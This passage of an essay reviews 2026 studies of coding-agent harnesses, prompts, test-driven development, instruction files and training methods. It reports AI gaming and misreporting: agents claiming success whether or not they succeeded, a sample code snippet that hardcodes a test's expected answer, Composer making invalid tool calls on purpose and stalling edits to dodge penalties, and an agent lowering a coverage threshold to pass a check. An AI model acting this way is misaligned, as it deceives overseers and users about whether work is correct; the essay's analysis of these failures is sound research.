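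*SWE-Serve* cites the same finding from DeepSWE, another 2026 benchmark of long engineering tasks. The current DeepSWE leaderboard can't be used to check that finding because, as Epoch AI explains, every entry uses the same harness, mini-SWE-agent. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for finding bugs in interactive software, tested GPT-5.6 Luna in five harnesses. A well-matched harness helped, but the choice of model accounted for most of the variation between agents.

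Hu and colleagues also added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and measured the effect on ProgramBench. Dedicated tools for reading, writing and finding files raised the scores of the two strongest models by 4.6 and 3.5 points. The scores rose by 5.9 and 4.5 points with helpers designed for this task, which studied the original program, compared it with the new one and reviewed the result. A to-do list helped a little. Helpers with general roles such as architect and tester lowered the scores, as did compressing the agent's history.

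The job-specific helpers are the best evidence that direction can still help a strong model, since a person decided that these comparisons were worth making. Much of their help was feedback. In a task to rebuild the data-processing tool jq, Qwen3.7-Max ran the original program 133 times in the bare harness but passed only 25 per cent of the tests. With all the parts added, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68 per cent.

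More engineering doesn't reliably produce a better harness. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 35 successive releases of the Qwen Code harness on 50 tasks with one fixed model. They found no significant improvement in the share of tasks solved, though later releases used nearly twice as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Fifty tasks are too few to rule out a small gain. Many users who complained that an agent had gotten worse blamed the model, but this study shows that the harness could also be the cause.

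### What developers have removed and kept

Companies that make coding agents have been shortening the instructions they give to models. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) interviewed Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic, whose team had cut Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions for the model, by 80 per cent for the newest models. Shihipar said that earlier models needed many examples, whereas newer ones were more creative than the examples. The team also removed prohibitions that could conflict with a user's request.

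Wu explained that some instructions were right about 90 per cent of the time and misled the model otherwise. One told it always to verify changes to a user interface, even if the user only wanted to replace a piece of text. Willison also quotes OpenAI's advice for GPT-5.6. In a sample of the company's internal tests, leaner prompts improved scores by roughly 10 to 15 per cent and cut token use by 41 to 66 per cent. If those results hold more widely, long prompts are unnecessary and do some harm. But both companies rely on internal tests, and Wu said her team isn't completely confident that a given change to the prompt is an improvement.

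Claude Code has gained permission checks even as it has lost some of its tools. In its auto mode, which Anthropic released publicly in March 2026, a second model judges each action against what the user asked for and can block it. The team removed separate search tools because the model could search from the command line, but kept the file-editing tool, mainly to show users each change and ask for approval.

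Barbaste and colleagues found a similar division in the source code of eleven coding agents. Each agent has to handle seven things: the agent loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory, permissions, coordination between agents, and extensions. Claude Code has 43 tools, while mini-SWE-agent has one. For permissions, mini-SWE-agent has only limits on cost and steps, while Codex combines written rules, a model that reviews approval requests, and sandboxes for three operating systems.

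The products in the study contain millions of lines of code, although mini-SWE-agent gets benchmark scores in the same range. Barbaste and colleagues attribute the extra code to safety, recovery from failures, cost control and extensions. They didn't measure how well each part works, so a part's presence shows only that its developers want it. They also compared versions from April and July 2026 and found that developers were moving rules about the agent's behaviour from the prompt into configuration. A prompt can therefore get shorter without an equal reduction in human guidance, especially as companies can also train the same behaviour into the model.

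A case from business software shows why feedback remains useful. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) gave agents a command line and asked them to run parts of a fictional company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 80 per cent on easy tasks, but it and GPT-5 broke down on complicated ones. Told to order only from American vendors, one agent searched the vendors' names for words such as "American" and "Northern" instead of checking their addresses, and its code ran without an error. Across the tasks, the agents almost always reported success, whether or not they had succeeded.

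Those models date from 2025, and a later one might well check the address. But any model can make a similar mistake, and the software gave no sign that anything was wrong. A check that rejected foreign vendors would have exposed the mistake. Ivanov and colleagues expect such specialised tools and guardrails to remain important in the near term, but they warn that each one addresses a single failure and that general methods may eventually outperform them.

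### Workflows with a short life

In *The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory* (October 2026), the developer Stanislav Zmiev argues that each new model makes some popular workflow useless. His first example is OpenAI's o1, whose built-in reasoning made it unnecessary to ask a model to think step by step. He says Claude Sonnet 3.7 removed the need for meticulously written prompts. GPT-5.4, in his account, could keep track of a long list of tasks, so it no longer needed a separate planning mode, most of spec-driven development, or a "Ralph loop", which keeps restarting an agent until the work is done.

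Claude Fable 5 made good decisions but was expensive, so developers had a cheaper model do the work and ask Fable for advice. Then Claude Opus 5.5 made similar decisions at a fraction of the price, and Zmiev considers that arrangement obsolete too. He says the same of "factories", elaborate systems that impose many rules and constraints on agents. He argues that people often adopt a workflow, or keep using it, after the best models no longer need it.

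Zmiev's chronology is a practitioner's account, and he offers no measurements for most entries. The ProgramBench results are also evidence against a general claim that a strong model does worse with added structure. He recommends a short, plain prompt in Claude Code, which is itself one of the largest harnesses, so his argument is mostly about the procedures that users add on top of a harness. He agrees that many skills and guardrails are still relevant. Even a short-lived workflow may have been worth using if it prevented enough failures before a better model arrived.

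Zmiev makes an exception for weaker models, especially small ones that people run on their own computers. Claude Code's developers make the same exception, since they still give older models the full system prompt. The Gemma 4 result also gives some support to this exception. But on ProgramBench, the weaker models couldn't make good use of the more complex harness. A model may need help and still be unable to follow a complicated procedure, so a team using a small model has to test whether a workflow helps it.

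According to Lance Martin, Hyung Won Chung, then a researcher at OpenAI, advised developers to add the structure needed for the computation and data available now and remove it later, because such shortcuts eventually limit further improvement. Martin learned how hard removing structure is when he built a system that researches a topic on the web and writes a report. Models were unreliable at using tools in 2024, so he avoided them and prescribed a workflow. One call to the model divided the report into sections, and several workers then researched and wrote them in parallel.

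Models soon became better at using tools, but Martin's workflow kept his system from benefiting. He replaced the workflow with a group of agents that could plan their own research. The reports were still disjointed because each agent wrote its own section, which reflected an assumption he had kept from the old design. The problem eased only when he moved all the writing to a final step after the research. When a team adopts a new model, it can look for assumptions like this by running its own tasks with each part of the harness switched off in turn.

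## Do human development methods improve an agent's work?

A developer can ask a coding agent to use test-driven development. To find out whether this helps, a researcher can give one agent the same task many times, with and without the request, and count how often the program works. The programmer Dan Luu published an unusually large experiment of this kind in September 2026.

### One task, thirty prompts

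Luu gave agents the standard for Zstd, a data compression format, and asked them to implement it in Rust. He had already used this task to compare programming languages. One group got no further instructions. Others got a short addition, such as "Use test-driven development" or "Use Lean 4", a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. There were 26 of these conditions, including the plain prompt. In four more, agents also had a skill about testing, which is an instruction file they can open when it seems relevant. Luu wrote one of the skills, and Codex found the other three when he asked it for suitable ones.

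Every run used Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, at either medium or very high reasoning effort. Luu ran each condition 80 times at each effort level, for 4,800 runs in all. A run succeeded only if the program passed all the held-out tests, which the agent couldn't see.

No addition to the prompt did much better than the plain prompt, which scored well above average. In Luu's ranking by correctness, the plain prompt came ninth of 30 and test-driven development (TDD) came 24th. TDD also did poorly when he had agents implement IMAP, an email standard. He had predicted that TDD would underperform, though with only 55 per cent confidence.

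### How much of the ranking is chance?

An agent's results vary from run to run. If the true pass rate is 50 per cent, the standard error over 80 runs is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 80), or about 5.6 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such conditions is about 7.9 points, so the conditions have to differ by roughly 15 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Pooling the two effort levels lowers that threshold to about 11 points. Even if all 30 conditions had the same true pass rate, chance alone would separate the best from the worst by about 23 points on average at a single effort level.

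One prompt just told the agent to "make no mistakes". It ranked sixth, ahead of the plain prompt, but Luu found no real difference between the two in what the agents did, and he warns against drawing strong conclusions from the ranking. His experiment can't rule out that asking for TDD helps or hurts by a few points, but it makes a large gain on this task very unlikely.

An overall score can mislead even after 160 runs. A skill from ECC, a collection with 250,000 stars on GitHub, scored almost as well as the plain prompt. Luu then checked when each agent had opened the skill's file. The seven agents that never opened it and the nine that opened it late all passed every test. The agents that the skill influenced, partly through its TDD instructions, scored below average.

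### More tests, but easier ones

Luu learned more from reading what the agents did than from the ranking. Agents told to use TDD wrote twice as many tests as those given the plain prompt, and switched more often between tests and code. In 67 of 160 runs they had a failing test before they wrote any substantial code, which never happened with the plain prompt. But few of them worked in the small steps that TDD calls for, and they were more likely to write tests that avoided the hard cases. For example, Zstd can split compressed data into four streams, with a small table that shows where each one starts. Agents sometimes tested this feature with four identical streams, so a program that mixed them up could still pass. Some agents also tested whether their program reversed a sequence of bits by using a sequence that is the same in both directions.

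Formal verification tools, which check proofs that a program meets a precise specification, didn't help much either. Verus can prove properties of the Rust code itself, but agents used it only for abstract statements about Zstd. One proof assumed that three numbers were positive and within a limit, and concluded that two of them were. Agents using TLA+, a language for modelling how a system behaves, built a model in 159 of 160 runs, but Luu found no case where the model led to a change in the code. Kani, which checks Rust code directly, caught one non-trivial bug in 160 runs. In all these conditions, agents mostly relied on the ordinary tests they would have written anyway.

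The agents got less out of fuzzing, which means testing a program on random inputs, because they used it superficially. They mostly sent random bytes, which the program rejected as invalid. In 10 of 160 runs they generated random inputs with the right structure, and about half of those runs found real bugs.

*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) removed all the human-written tests from a set of projects and asked three leading agents to replace them. The share of vacuous tests was higher in Rust than in Python, and Rust itself may have contributed. Claude Code also wrote about five times as many tests as Codex to reach similar coverage, so the number of tests is a poor guide to how much they check.

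### Instruction files

Many teams write their methods and conventions into a file such as AGENTS.md, which the agent receives with every task. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help. They ran four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such a file, and on 300 SWE-bench tasks from projects without one. The agents also generated their own files for both sets. The developers' files raised the share of tasks solved by an average of 2.4 percentage points, while the generated files lowered it by 0.5 points on one set and 2 points on the other. None of these changes was statistically significant. The generated files also made the work 20 to 23 per cent more expensive.

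The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, but this extra work didn't lead to many more correct solutions.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, got a similar result with newer models. Claude Code and Codex passed between 53 and 59 per cent of attempts, with or without the project's instructions. Khatri had only 17 tasks and calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 10 percentage points would take 120 to 200. In the attempts that narrowly failed, the agents had chosen the wrong design or made a mistake in the code, and no fact in the instruction file would have prevented these errors.

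One project's file did seem to help by warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the whole suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished about 24 per cent sooner. The comparison covers only five tasks, but it fits Gloaguen and colleagues' recommendation to limit these files to things the agent can't learn from the project itself, such as unusual conventions.

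### Telling an agent how to work, or which tests to run

Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) compared these two kinds of help in *TDAD*. They studied regressions, where a change breaks something that used to work. Their tool analyses a project and maps each source file to the tests that a change to it could affect. The agent looks up the files it has edited and runs the matching tests before submitting its work. They tried this on 100 SWE-bench tasks with a small model, Qwen3-Coder 30B.

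| | Plain prompt | TDD instructions | TDD instructions and test map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Tasks on which the agent proposed a change | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Changes that broke at least one test | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| Share of previously passing tests that broke | 6.1% | 9.9% | 1.8% |

Alonso and colleagues conclude that TDD instructions on their own made regressions worse, but their experiment doesn't show that asking for TDD causes regressions, and it gives only weak evidence that the map prevents them. A few changes account for most of the broken tests. With the TDD instructions, four changes broke 683 of the 799 tests that failed. With the plain prompt, two changes broke 402 of 562. Without those six changes, the agent broke fewer tests with the TDD instructions than with the plain prompt, 116 against 160. The number of changes that broke something was almost the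 same in all three conditions.

Alonso and colleagues did no significance tests, and they note that a stronger model might not be affected in the same way. Long instructions take up a larger part of what a small model can read at once. In a very small trial, their agent solved many more of the tasks after they shortened its instructions from 107 lines to 20.

### Models that act out a team

Researchers tried whole development processes before they tried single instructions. *SOEN-101* (2024) had groups of language models play the roles in a software team. The groups followed Waterfall, which completes each stage before starting the next, or TDD, or Scrum, which uses short cycles and frequent meetings.

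The stricter processes did badly in later experiments. *Evaluating Classical Software Process Models as Coordination Mechanisms for LLM-Based Software Generation* (2025) reports a median failure rate of 40 per cent for code from Agile teams, 90 per cent for the V-model, which pairs each design stage with a stage of testing, and 100 per cent for Waterfall. *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation* (2025) compared Waterfall teams with a single plain prompt, which gave the most correct code for two of the language models. Of the Waterfall versions with one stage removed, the one without testing did worst.

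These studies used models such as GPT-4o mini, which are now far out of date. But helpers with general roles also lowered the scores of much stronger models on ProgramBench. A human team needs roles and handovers partly because no one person has time to do everything. A single agent needs them less, and it loses information whenever it passes work to another agent.

### Why does naming a method do so little?

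TDD may not suit agents. *TDD inside the agent loop*, an article from the consultancy Thoughtworks, finds that several of the benefits people get from TDD depend on human psychology. Writing a test first makes a programmer stop and think about how other code will use the new function. Beck's main reason for TDD was to manage fear, since each passing test is progress that a programmer can rely on. An agent has no fear to manage, and it can write the test and plan the code at the same time.

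The article also reports a small trial in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote programs with and without TDD, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged them without knowing which were which. The programs written without TDD usually ranked higher. Opus said this was because the agents without TDD designed the whole program before they started, while those with TDD kept whatever design their first test had led to. TDD also used between 3 and 8.5 times as many tokens, though many of these were repeats of earlier text, which cost less. Three of the five rounds compared new TDD programs with the same two programs written without it, so the trial is even smaller than it looks.

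Yossi Kreinin suggested a related problem to Luu, which is that people who write tests first have to guess which parts of the code will be difficult. After writing the code, they would know and could aim tests at those parts. This would explain the four identical streams, but Luu saw the same weak tests from agents that used Verus and had not been told to write tests first.

Some evidence, however, favours telling agents to write tests first. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), removing that instruction from a prompt lowered the scores of three models, though only by 0.6 to 1.7 points. On many tasks, an agent's approach to testing may hardly matter. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.2 wrote new test files on 2.4 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and solved 71.8 per cent of all tasks, while Kimi K2 Thinking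 wrote them on 97.6 per cent and solved 63.4 per cent. When they asked four models to write more or fewer test files, the number of tasks solved changed by at most 13 out of 500.

Another explanation is that agents don't really do TDD when a prompt asks for it, so the experiments haven't tested the method. None of the runs in the Thoughtworks trial followed it perfectly, and Luu says much the same of his. An agent can easily obey an instruction to use uv, because it only has to type a different command, but TDD requires judgement at every step about what to test next and how little code to write.

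This explanation is probably right about what happened, but it doesn't mean that following the process more closely would have helped. Agents that read the ECC skill earlier followed more of it and did worse. Nobody has yet shown what a strong agent would achieve with TDD as Beck practises it.

Naming different methods in the instructions can still help to get varied attempts at the same problem. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave one model eight sets of instructions, including TDD, agile delivery and root-cause analysis. At least one of the eight attempts was correct on 61 per cent of 500 tasks, more than any single method achieved. Eight ordinary attempts by the same model, under somewhat different settings, included a correct one on about 48 per cent. To benefit from this, a team must be able to pick out the correct attempt, which again depends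 on good tests.

### Enforcing a method

A harness can enforce a rule whether or not the model would have followed it. It can do this with hooks, which *YUL* (2026) describes as commands that run at fixed points in the agent loop and can block an action. The system in *TDD Governance for Multi-Agent Code Generation via Prompt Engineering* (2026) refuses to generate code until a failing test exists, and reverses any code cleanup that makes a test fail. *Introducing Consort* (2026) argues that such controls are weak if the agent can edit them, so it prevents the agent from editing them. By contrast, *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) studies a process with an approval gate at every stage, where nearly all the controls are instructions to the model they are meant to restrain.

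But an agent can satisfy a rule without gaining anything from it. Please Engage (2026), a programmer's blog, points out that a test will fail simply because it calls a function that doesn't exist yet. A hook would accept that failure, although the failure gives no reason to think the test checks the right behaviour.

Mohsin and colleagues checked that an agent's tests could detect the bug, without requiring the agent to write them first. Their harness ran each test twice, once with the agent's fix in place and once with the fix removed. A test that passed both times earned no credit, because it couldn't have detected the bug. A search over several attempts solved 264 of 500 tasks with the second run and 237 without it. In TDD, a programmer learns the same thing by seeing the test fail before writing the fix, but the harness can check a test even if the agent wrote it last. The model was small,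 so a stronger agent might gain less.

A larger gain came from giving agents good tests and a way to run them. In *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications*, Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026) had agents build 20 web applications and gave every agent a list of tests written by people. In the baseline, the agent could only read the tests. In the other conditions, a second model opened the application in a browser, tried each test and reported what went wrong. Depending on the condition, the harness required the agent to pass the tests for one feature before starting the next, had it build everything and then repair it, or let it decide when to test.

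| Model | Baseline | One feature at a time | Build, then repair | Agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.8 | 84.6 | 83.2 | 91.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 65.1 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 87.3 |
| Qwen3.5, testing its own work | 75.0 | 79.8 | 70.6 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3.5, with Sonnet as tester | 75.0 | 84.4 | 81.8 | 84.4 |

The figures are accuracy in per cent on the human-written tests. The agents had practised on versions of those same tests, so the gains would probably be smaller on requirements nobody had written down for them. Even so, strict enforcement had no clear advantage. Sonnet did best when it could decide for itself, though with 20 applications the margins of error overlap. Accurate feedback mattered more. When Qwen3.5 tested its own work, it often reported its own browser mistakes as faults in the application, and the agent then wasted its attempts repairing things that already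 worked.

Together, these experiments support enforcing checks over procedures. A team can require that certain tests pass and that each test is able to fail, and let the agent choose what order it writes them in.

### Developers who recommend TDD

Some experienced developers do ask agents for TDD. Willison (2026), in *Changes to Red/green TDD*, recommends ending a prompt with "Use red/green TDD". He writes that every good model understands the phrase, including the need to confirm that the new tests fail. His example is a small function that extracts headings from a document, which is far easier to test thoroughly than Zstd.

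Luu's agents did write more tests, and wrote them earlier, when he asked for TDD, so a developer who uses Willison's prompt will see a change. That change may have benefits that Luu didn't measure, because he scored only whether the program worked at the end of one task, and a developer may want tests that catch mistakes in later changes. But the benefit depends on the quality of the tests, and Luu found that they tended to miss the hard cases. In the Thoughtworks trial, the tests from TDD were no better at detecting deliberately introduced faults.

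*Where Are the Test Driven Agentic Workflows, Anyway?* (Please Engage, 2026) predicts that TDD will improve agents' work but reports that agents won't follow it just because they are told to. A later post describes more success with a detailed prompt that nests small tests inside a larger test of the feature's behaviour.

In the strongest case Willison presents, as in the million-line translation Dix described, good checks already existed. A developer used agents to translate part of a JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust in two weeks, and estimated that it would have taken him months by hand. Willison credits both the official JavaScript test suite and the old program. The developer also used hundreds of small prompts to direct what the agents translated and in what order.

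### What worked better for Luu

The skill Luu wrote himself scored highest of all 30 conditions, though this could be due to chance, since one of them had to come first. It asks the agent to list likely mistakes before it starts, and to choose checks that would give a different result if it had made one of them. For random tests, it tells the agent to prefer inputs that reach interesting parts of the program. Luu wrote it in about two minutes and doesn't think it is ready to use. Agents almost never followed its advice to work out risky results again from scratch.

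Luu suspects that the other skills did badly because they resemble tutorials. A model can already explain property-based testing, so a long explanation adds cost without changing much. The official skill for one testing library raised the cost of a run by 26 per cent at medium effort and 41 per cent at very high effort, without improving correctness. Luu thinks a few sentences about the mistakes a particular model tends to make would help more, although they might have to change with the next model.

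In his own work, Luu gets good tests by helping the agent set up a sensible structure and then letting it add to it with little supervision. He also looks at the agent's work and types a few more sentences when it goes wrong, which his experiment didn't allow. Jamie Brandon told him about a similar experience. On one project, agents said they were writing snapshot tests, which compare a program's output with a saved copy, but wrote ordinary unit tests. On another, Brandon moved the tests into a separate package and told the agents to keep them there and not to change the program's public interface. After that, they wrote reasonable tests of the whole program.

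## Can agents develop better practices of their own?

Developers can let an agent find its own method instead of prescribing one. Training can strengthen whatever habits lead to success, a search can revise the agent's workflow or harness, and the agent can write notes for itself. Training stores the result in the model's weights, while searches and notes produce files that people can read.

### Habits from training

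*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in agent, trained its model. Cursor started with an open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, trained it further on code, and then used reinforcement learning. In this last stage, several copies of the model attempt the same task, and the system compares each copy's score with the group's average. Training then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

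Suppose two of eight attempts pass, with passing scored 1 and failing scored 0. The average is 0.25, so each successful attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Every action in an attempt gets that attempt's weight, whether or not the action helped. So the model learns to run the tests early only if, over many tasks, it does so more often in attempts that succeed. If all eight attempts pass, the model learns nothing about correctness from that task.

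A common version of this method also divides each weight by the standard deviation of the scores in the group. Cursor leaves this step out because it magnifies trivial differences. If all eight attempts pass and one earns an extra 0.01 for style, the division gives that attempt a weight of 2.65, the same weight it would get if it were the only one to pass. A model's habits therefore depend partly on technical choices unrelated to software engineering.

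An earlier post, Cursor's *Composer*, reports that the first version of the model learned on its own during training to run complex searches, fix errors found by a linter (a program that flags suspicious code), and write and run unit tests. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that OpenAI's o3 likewise learned to check a fast program's output against that of a slow, simple one. Programmers had long used all these techniques, and both models had been trained on a great deal of human code, so training may have selected human practices rather than produced new ones.

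Cursor found that reinforcement learning raised both Composer 2's average score and its chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts. If training had only made the model more consistent at what it could already do, as some researchers suspect of reinforcement learning in general, only the average would have risen. Composer 2 therefore seems to have learned to solve some problems it couldn't solve before, though this doesn't show that it used new methods.

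Composer 2 also picked up habits that its developers didn't want. It started to write long passages of reasoning in code comments, and sometimes it used only the terminal and ignored its other tools. The developers watched for such behaviour and added rewards to correct it. They also penalise the model for leaving items on its to-do lists unfinished. They reward coding style and brevity too, so if Composer's code is readable, those rewards are part of the reason.

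Training can make an agent test better as well as more often. An agent that writes both a repair and its tests can make the same mistake in both, so that a wrong repair passes. *ExecCritic* (2026) uses separate agents for the two jobs. A test agent writes the tests, the harness freezes them, and a repair agent then changes the code but cannot change the tests. Without these tests, the repair agent solved 61.2 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench Verified. Bad tests from an untrained Qwen model lowered the figure to 57.3 per cent, while tests from GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 65.3 per cent.

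Reinforcement learning then raised the Qwen model's success rate from 22.2 to 62.2 per cent at writing tests that distinguish faulty code from a correct repair. With both the test agent and the repair agent trained, the system solved 72.6 per cent of tasks. Training the repair agent accounts for part of that gain, but the result suggests that the weak tests Luu saw aren't a permanent limit.

### Searching for a better workflow

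A search can improve an agent without changing its model. A well-known early example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025. It is a coding agent that rewrites its own code, tests each new version on programming tasks, and keeps an archive of versions to build on.

In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) began with hand-built workflows for 19 tasks, such as solving murder mysteries, planning trips and calculating medical scores. The team, mostly current or future master's students, built them over about six weeks. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the workflows got 64 per cent of answers right and cost $0.70 per 100 problems. An agent that had the same tools but chose its own steps got 56 per cent right and cost $1.66.

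The researchers then asked whether a model could write such workflows. Each workflow is a Python program that can call ordinary tools and "pseudo-tools". A pseudo-tool is a call to a language model that sees only one part of the problem, such as a suspect's alibi. They tried two ways of learning the program:

- In code distillation, a strong model writes several candidate programs. The system runs them on training examples, picks the best, and sends its failures back to the model for another round. A program may decline to answer, and a single call to a language model then takes over.
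- In repeated revision, a supervising model reads the current program, the cost of each step, a sample of failures and the history of earlier edits. It then proposes a change. The system keeps the change if accuracy on the training examples rises, and usually discards it otherwise.

They also had a model learn the pseudo-tools from recorded attempts. It labelled each step, merged similar labels, and turned the most common kinds of step into pseudo-tools. The table shows the results on the eight tasks the team used to compare these methods.

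| System | Accuracy, eight tasks | Accuracy, five tasks | Cost per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made workflow | 55% | 64% | $0.49 |
| Agent that chooses its own steps | 44% | 52% | $1.15 |
| Distilled workflow, hand-made tools | 67% | 62% | $0.57 |
| Revised workflow, hand-made tools | 69% | 70% | $0.37 |
| Revised workflow, learned tools | 76% | 67% | $0.73 |

The five-task column leaves out planning meetings, planning trips and applying the rules of a basketball league. On these three tasks, the learning methods produced ordinary Python code that did not call a language model. The code, sometimes hundreds of steps long, extracted facts from the text by matching patterns and then searched for a solution. Accuracy on trip planning rose from 21 per cent to as much as 100 per cent.

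Kumar and colleagues call this a kind of reward hacking because the programs bypassed the tools the designers wanted them to use. Most of the programs also worked on new examples, though, and someone who only wants a correct trip plan has no reason to object. But the programs rely on matching patterns in how the problems are worded, so they could fail on a request worded differently.

Most of the improvement on the full set comes from those three tasks. On the other five, distilled workflows did slightly worse than hand-made ones, and revised workflows did 3 to 6 points better. That gain may be overstated, because the researchers chose the best of several revisions and reported its score on the same examples. The learned workflows were much cheaper than an agent that chose its own steps, but not consistently cheaper than hand-made ones. Still, a few rounds of automatic revision produced roughly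 the same results as weeks of student work.

### A harness that revises itself

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, applied the same idea to a coding agent. They cite Sutton's essay and build in little of their own method. The first version of their harness has a single tool, a command line. Other agents then improve it in a loop, all using GPT-5.4:

1. The coding agent attempts each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work, at least twice.
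2. The system checks the predictions that came with the previous round's edits, and undoes edits that didn't work.
3. A debugging agent reads the records of the attempts and writes a report on why each task succeeded or failed.
4. An editing agent changes the harness. For each edit, it records the evidence, the suspected cause, the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks it might break.
5. The system saves the new version and starts again.

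The editing agent can't change the tests, the model or how much the model may reason, because it could otherwise raise the score without improving the harness.

Over ten rounds and about 32 hours, the share of tasks solved rose from 69.7 to 77.0 per cent. OpenAI's Codex harness scored 71.9 per cent on the same tasks. The loop wrote a 1,364-line command-line tool that looks for requirements in nearby files, a memory of 12 lessons, a hook that forces one last check before the agent finishes, and 79 lines of general rules for the prompt. When Lin and colleagues added each part to the original harness separately, the memory raised the score to 75.3 per cent, the tool to 73.0 and the hook to 71.9. The general rules lowered the score to 67.4. An agent's own general advice seems no more useful than the tutorials and long instruction files that people write.

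The gain of 7.3 points amounts to six or seven tasks, and the loop had refined the harness on those same tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the finished harness solved 75.6 per cent of tasks instead of 75.2, a difference of two tasks in 500, though it used 12 per cent fewer tokens. On the original benchmark, three models from other companies gained between 5.1 and 10.1 points with the same harness. The improvements therefore seem to carry over between models more easily than between kinds of task, although strong agents also have little room left to improve on SWE-bench Verified.

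The editing agent was much better at predicting what its edits would fix than what they would break. About a third of the tasks it expected to fix improved, roughly five times the rate for random guesses. But it foresaw only 11 per cent of the tasks that got worse, compared with 5 per cent for random guesses. In this experiment, the loop could run all 89 tasks again to find what had broken. A company whose tests cover only part of its software would learn about some of the damage only when customers reported it.

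### Notes that agents write for themselves

Many people give agents skills like the ones in Luu's experiment. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such skills help, using 87 tasks in eight fields and 18 combinations of model and harness. Each task came with skills written by people and an automatic check of the result. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. The gain in software engineering was 11.6 points, the second smallest of the eight fields, perhaps because models already know more about programming than about subjects such as hydrology.

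For three of the combinations, the agent also wrote skills of its own and then solved the task with only those.

| Model and harness | Pass rate without skills | Change with human-written skills | Change with self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | +24.8 | −11.5 |

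Agents did worse with the self-written skills in every case. The loss was smaller in an earlier version of the benchmark, averaging 1.3 points according to the survey *SoK* (2026). Li and colleagues examined the records and found three causes: the agent never opened some of the skills, writing them took effort away from the task, and some contained mistakes stated confidently.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. The organisers rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so the human-written skills had in effect been selected for usefulness. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that such skills help substantially less when agents have to pick them out from irrelevant ones or search for them in a collection of 34,000. More importantly, the agents in the benchmark wrote their skills before trying the task. They could write down only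 what they already knew, or thought they knew, whereas the human authors could draw on experience in the field.

Agents do better when they revise a skill after seeing it fail. In *Evolve Where It Matters*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one model reviews a failed run and labels each instruction in the skill by whether the agent followed it, ignored it, or never met the situation it covers. A second model then decides what to change. In their example, a skill says to settle a total in US dollars, but the agent sees that all the orders are in euros and doesn't convert them. The instruction was right and the agent ignored it, so the revised version tells the agent to convert even when all the orders share one currency.

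On the same 87 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 39 without a skill, 35 with a skill it had written in advance, and 59 after up to five revisions. On 70 hard software-engineering tasks, the figures were 30, 34 and 45. But the agent revised each skill on the same task that measured its success, and stopped as soon as it passed. Repeated attempts help even if the skill doesn't improve. An agent with a 20 per cent chance of passing would succeed at least once in five attempts about 67 per cent of the time. Two rival methods, with the same starting skills and up to five revisions, each solved 52 of the 87 tasks, so a fairer estimate of what this method adds is seven tasks. These results apply to tasks that an agent will repeat, and they don't show that it learned anything useful for new ones.

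### When the score and the goal part ways

All these methods favour whatever raises a score, so they can all lead to reward hacking. Imagine that the online shop's test contains a mistake and expects £9 of tax on the £100 coat with the £20 discount, instead of £8. An agent that wants to pass can write this:

```python
def tax(price, discount):
    if price == 100 and discount == 20:
        return 9
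    return (price - discount) * 0.10
```

The second line detects the test and the third returns the expected answer. An honest agent would leave out both lines, fail the test and report that the test is wrong. Training that scores only whether the agent passes the test would reward the cheat and punish the honest agent.

Cursor has caught its own models exploiting rewards in less obvious ways. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) explains how the company trains Composer on customers' use of it, rewarding it, for instance, when they keep its edits. At first the system discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task and be penalized. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The developers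 noticed that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues also mention a model that split code into artificially small functions to score well on a complexity measure, so rewarding short functions as a stand-in for maintainable code is a real danger. They argue that fooling customers is harder than gaming a simulated task, and that each hack users expose helps the developers repair the reward. This works for faults that users notice within the hour or so it usually takes Composer to get feedback, but not for code that will be hard to change next year.

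Agents also take such shortcuts in ordinary use. In *Less Instructions, Better Agents*, a developer describes using a check that rejected code if the tests covered too little of it. The agent lowered the required percentage until the check passed.

### Cheating that spreads

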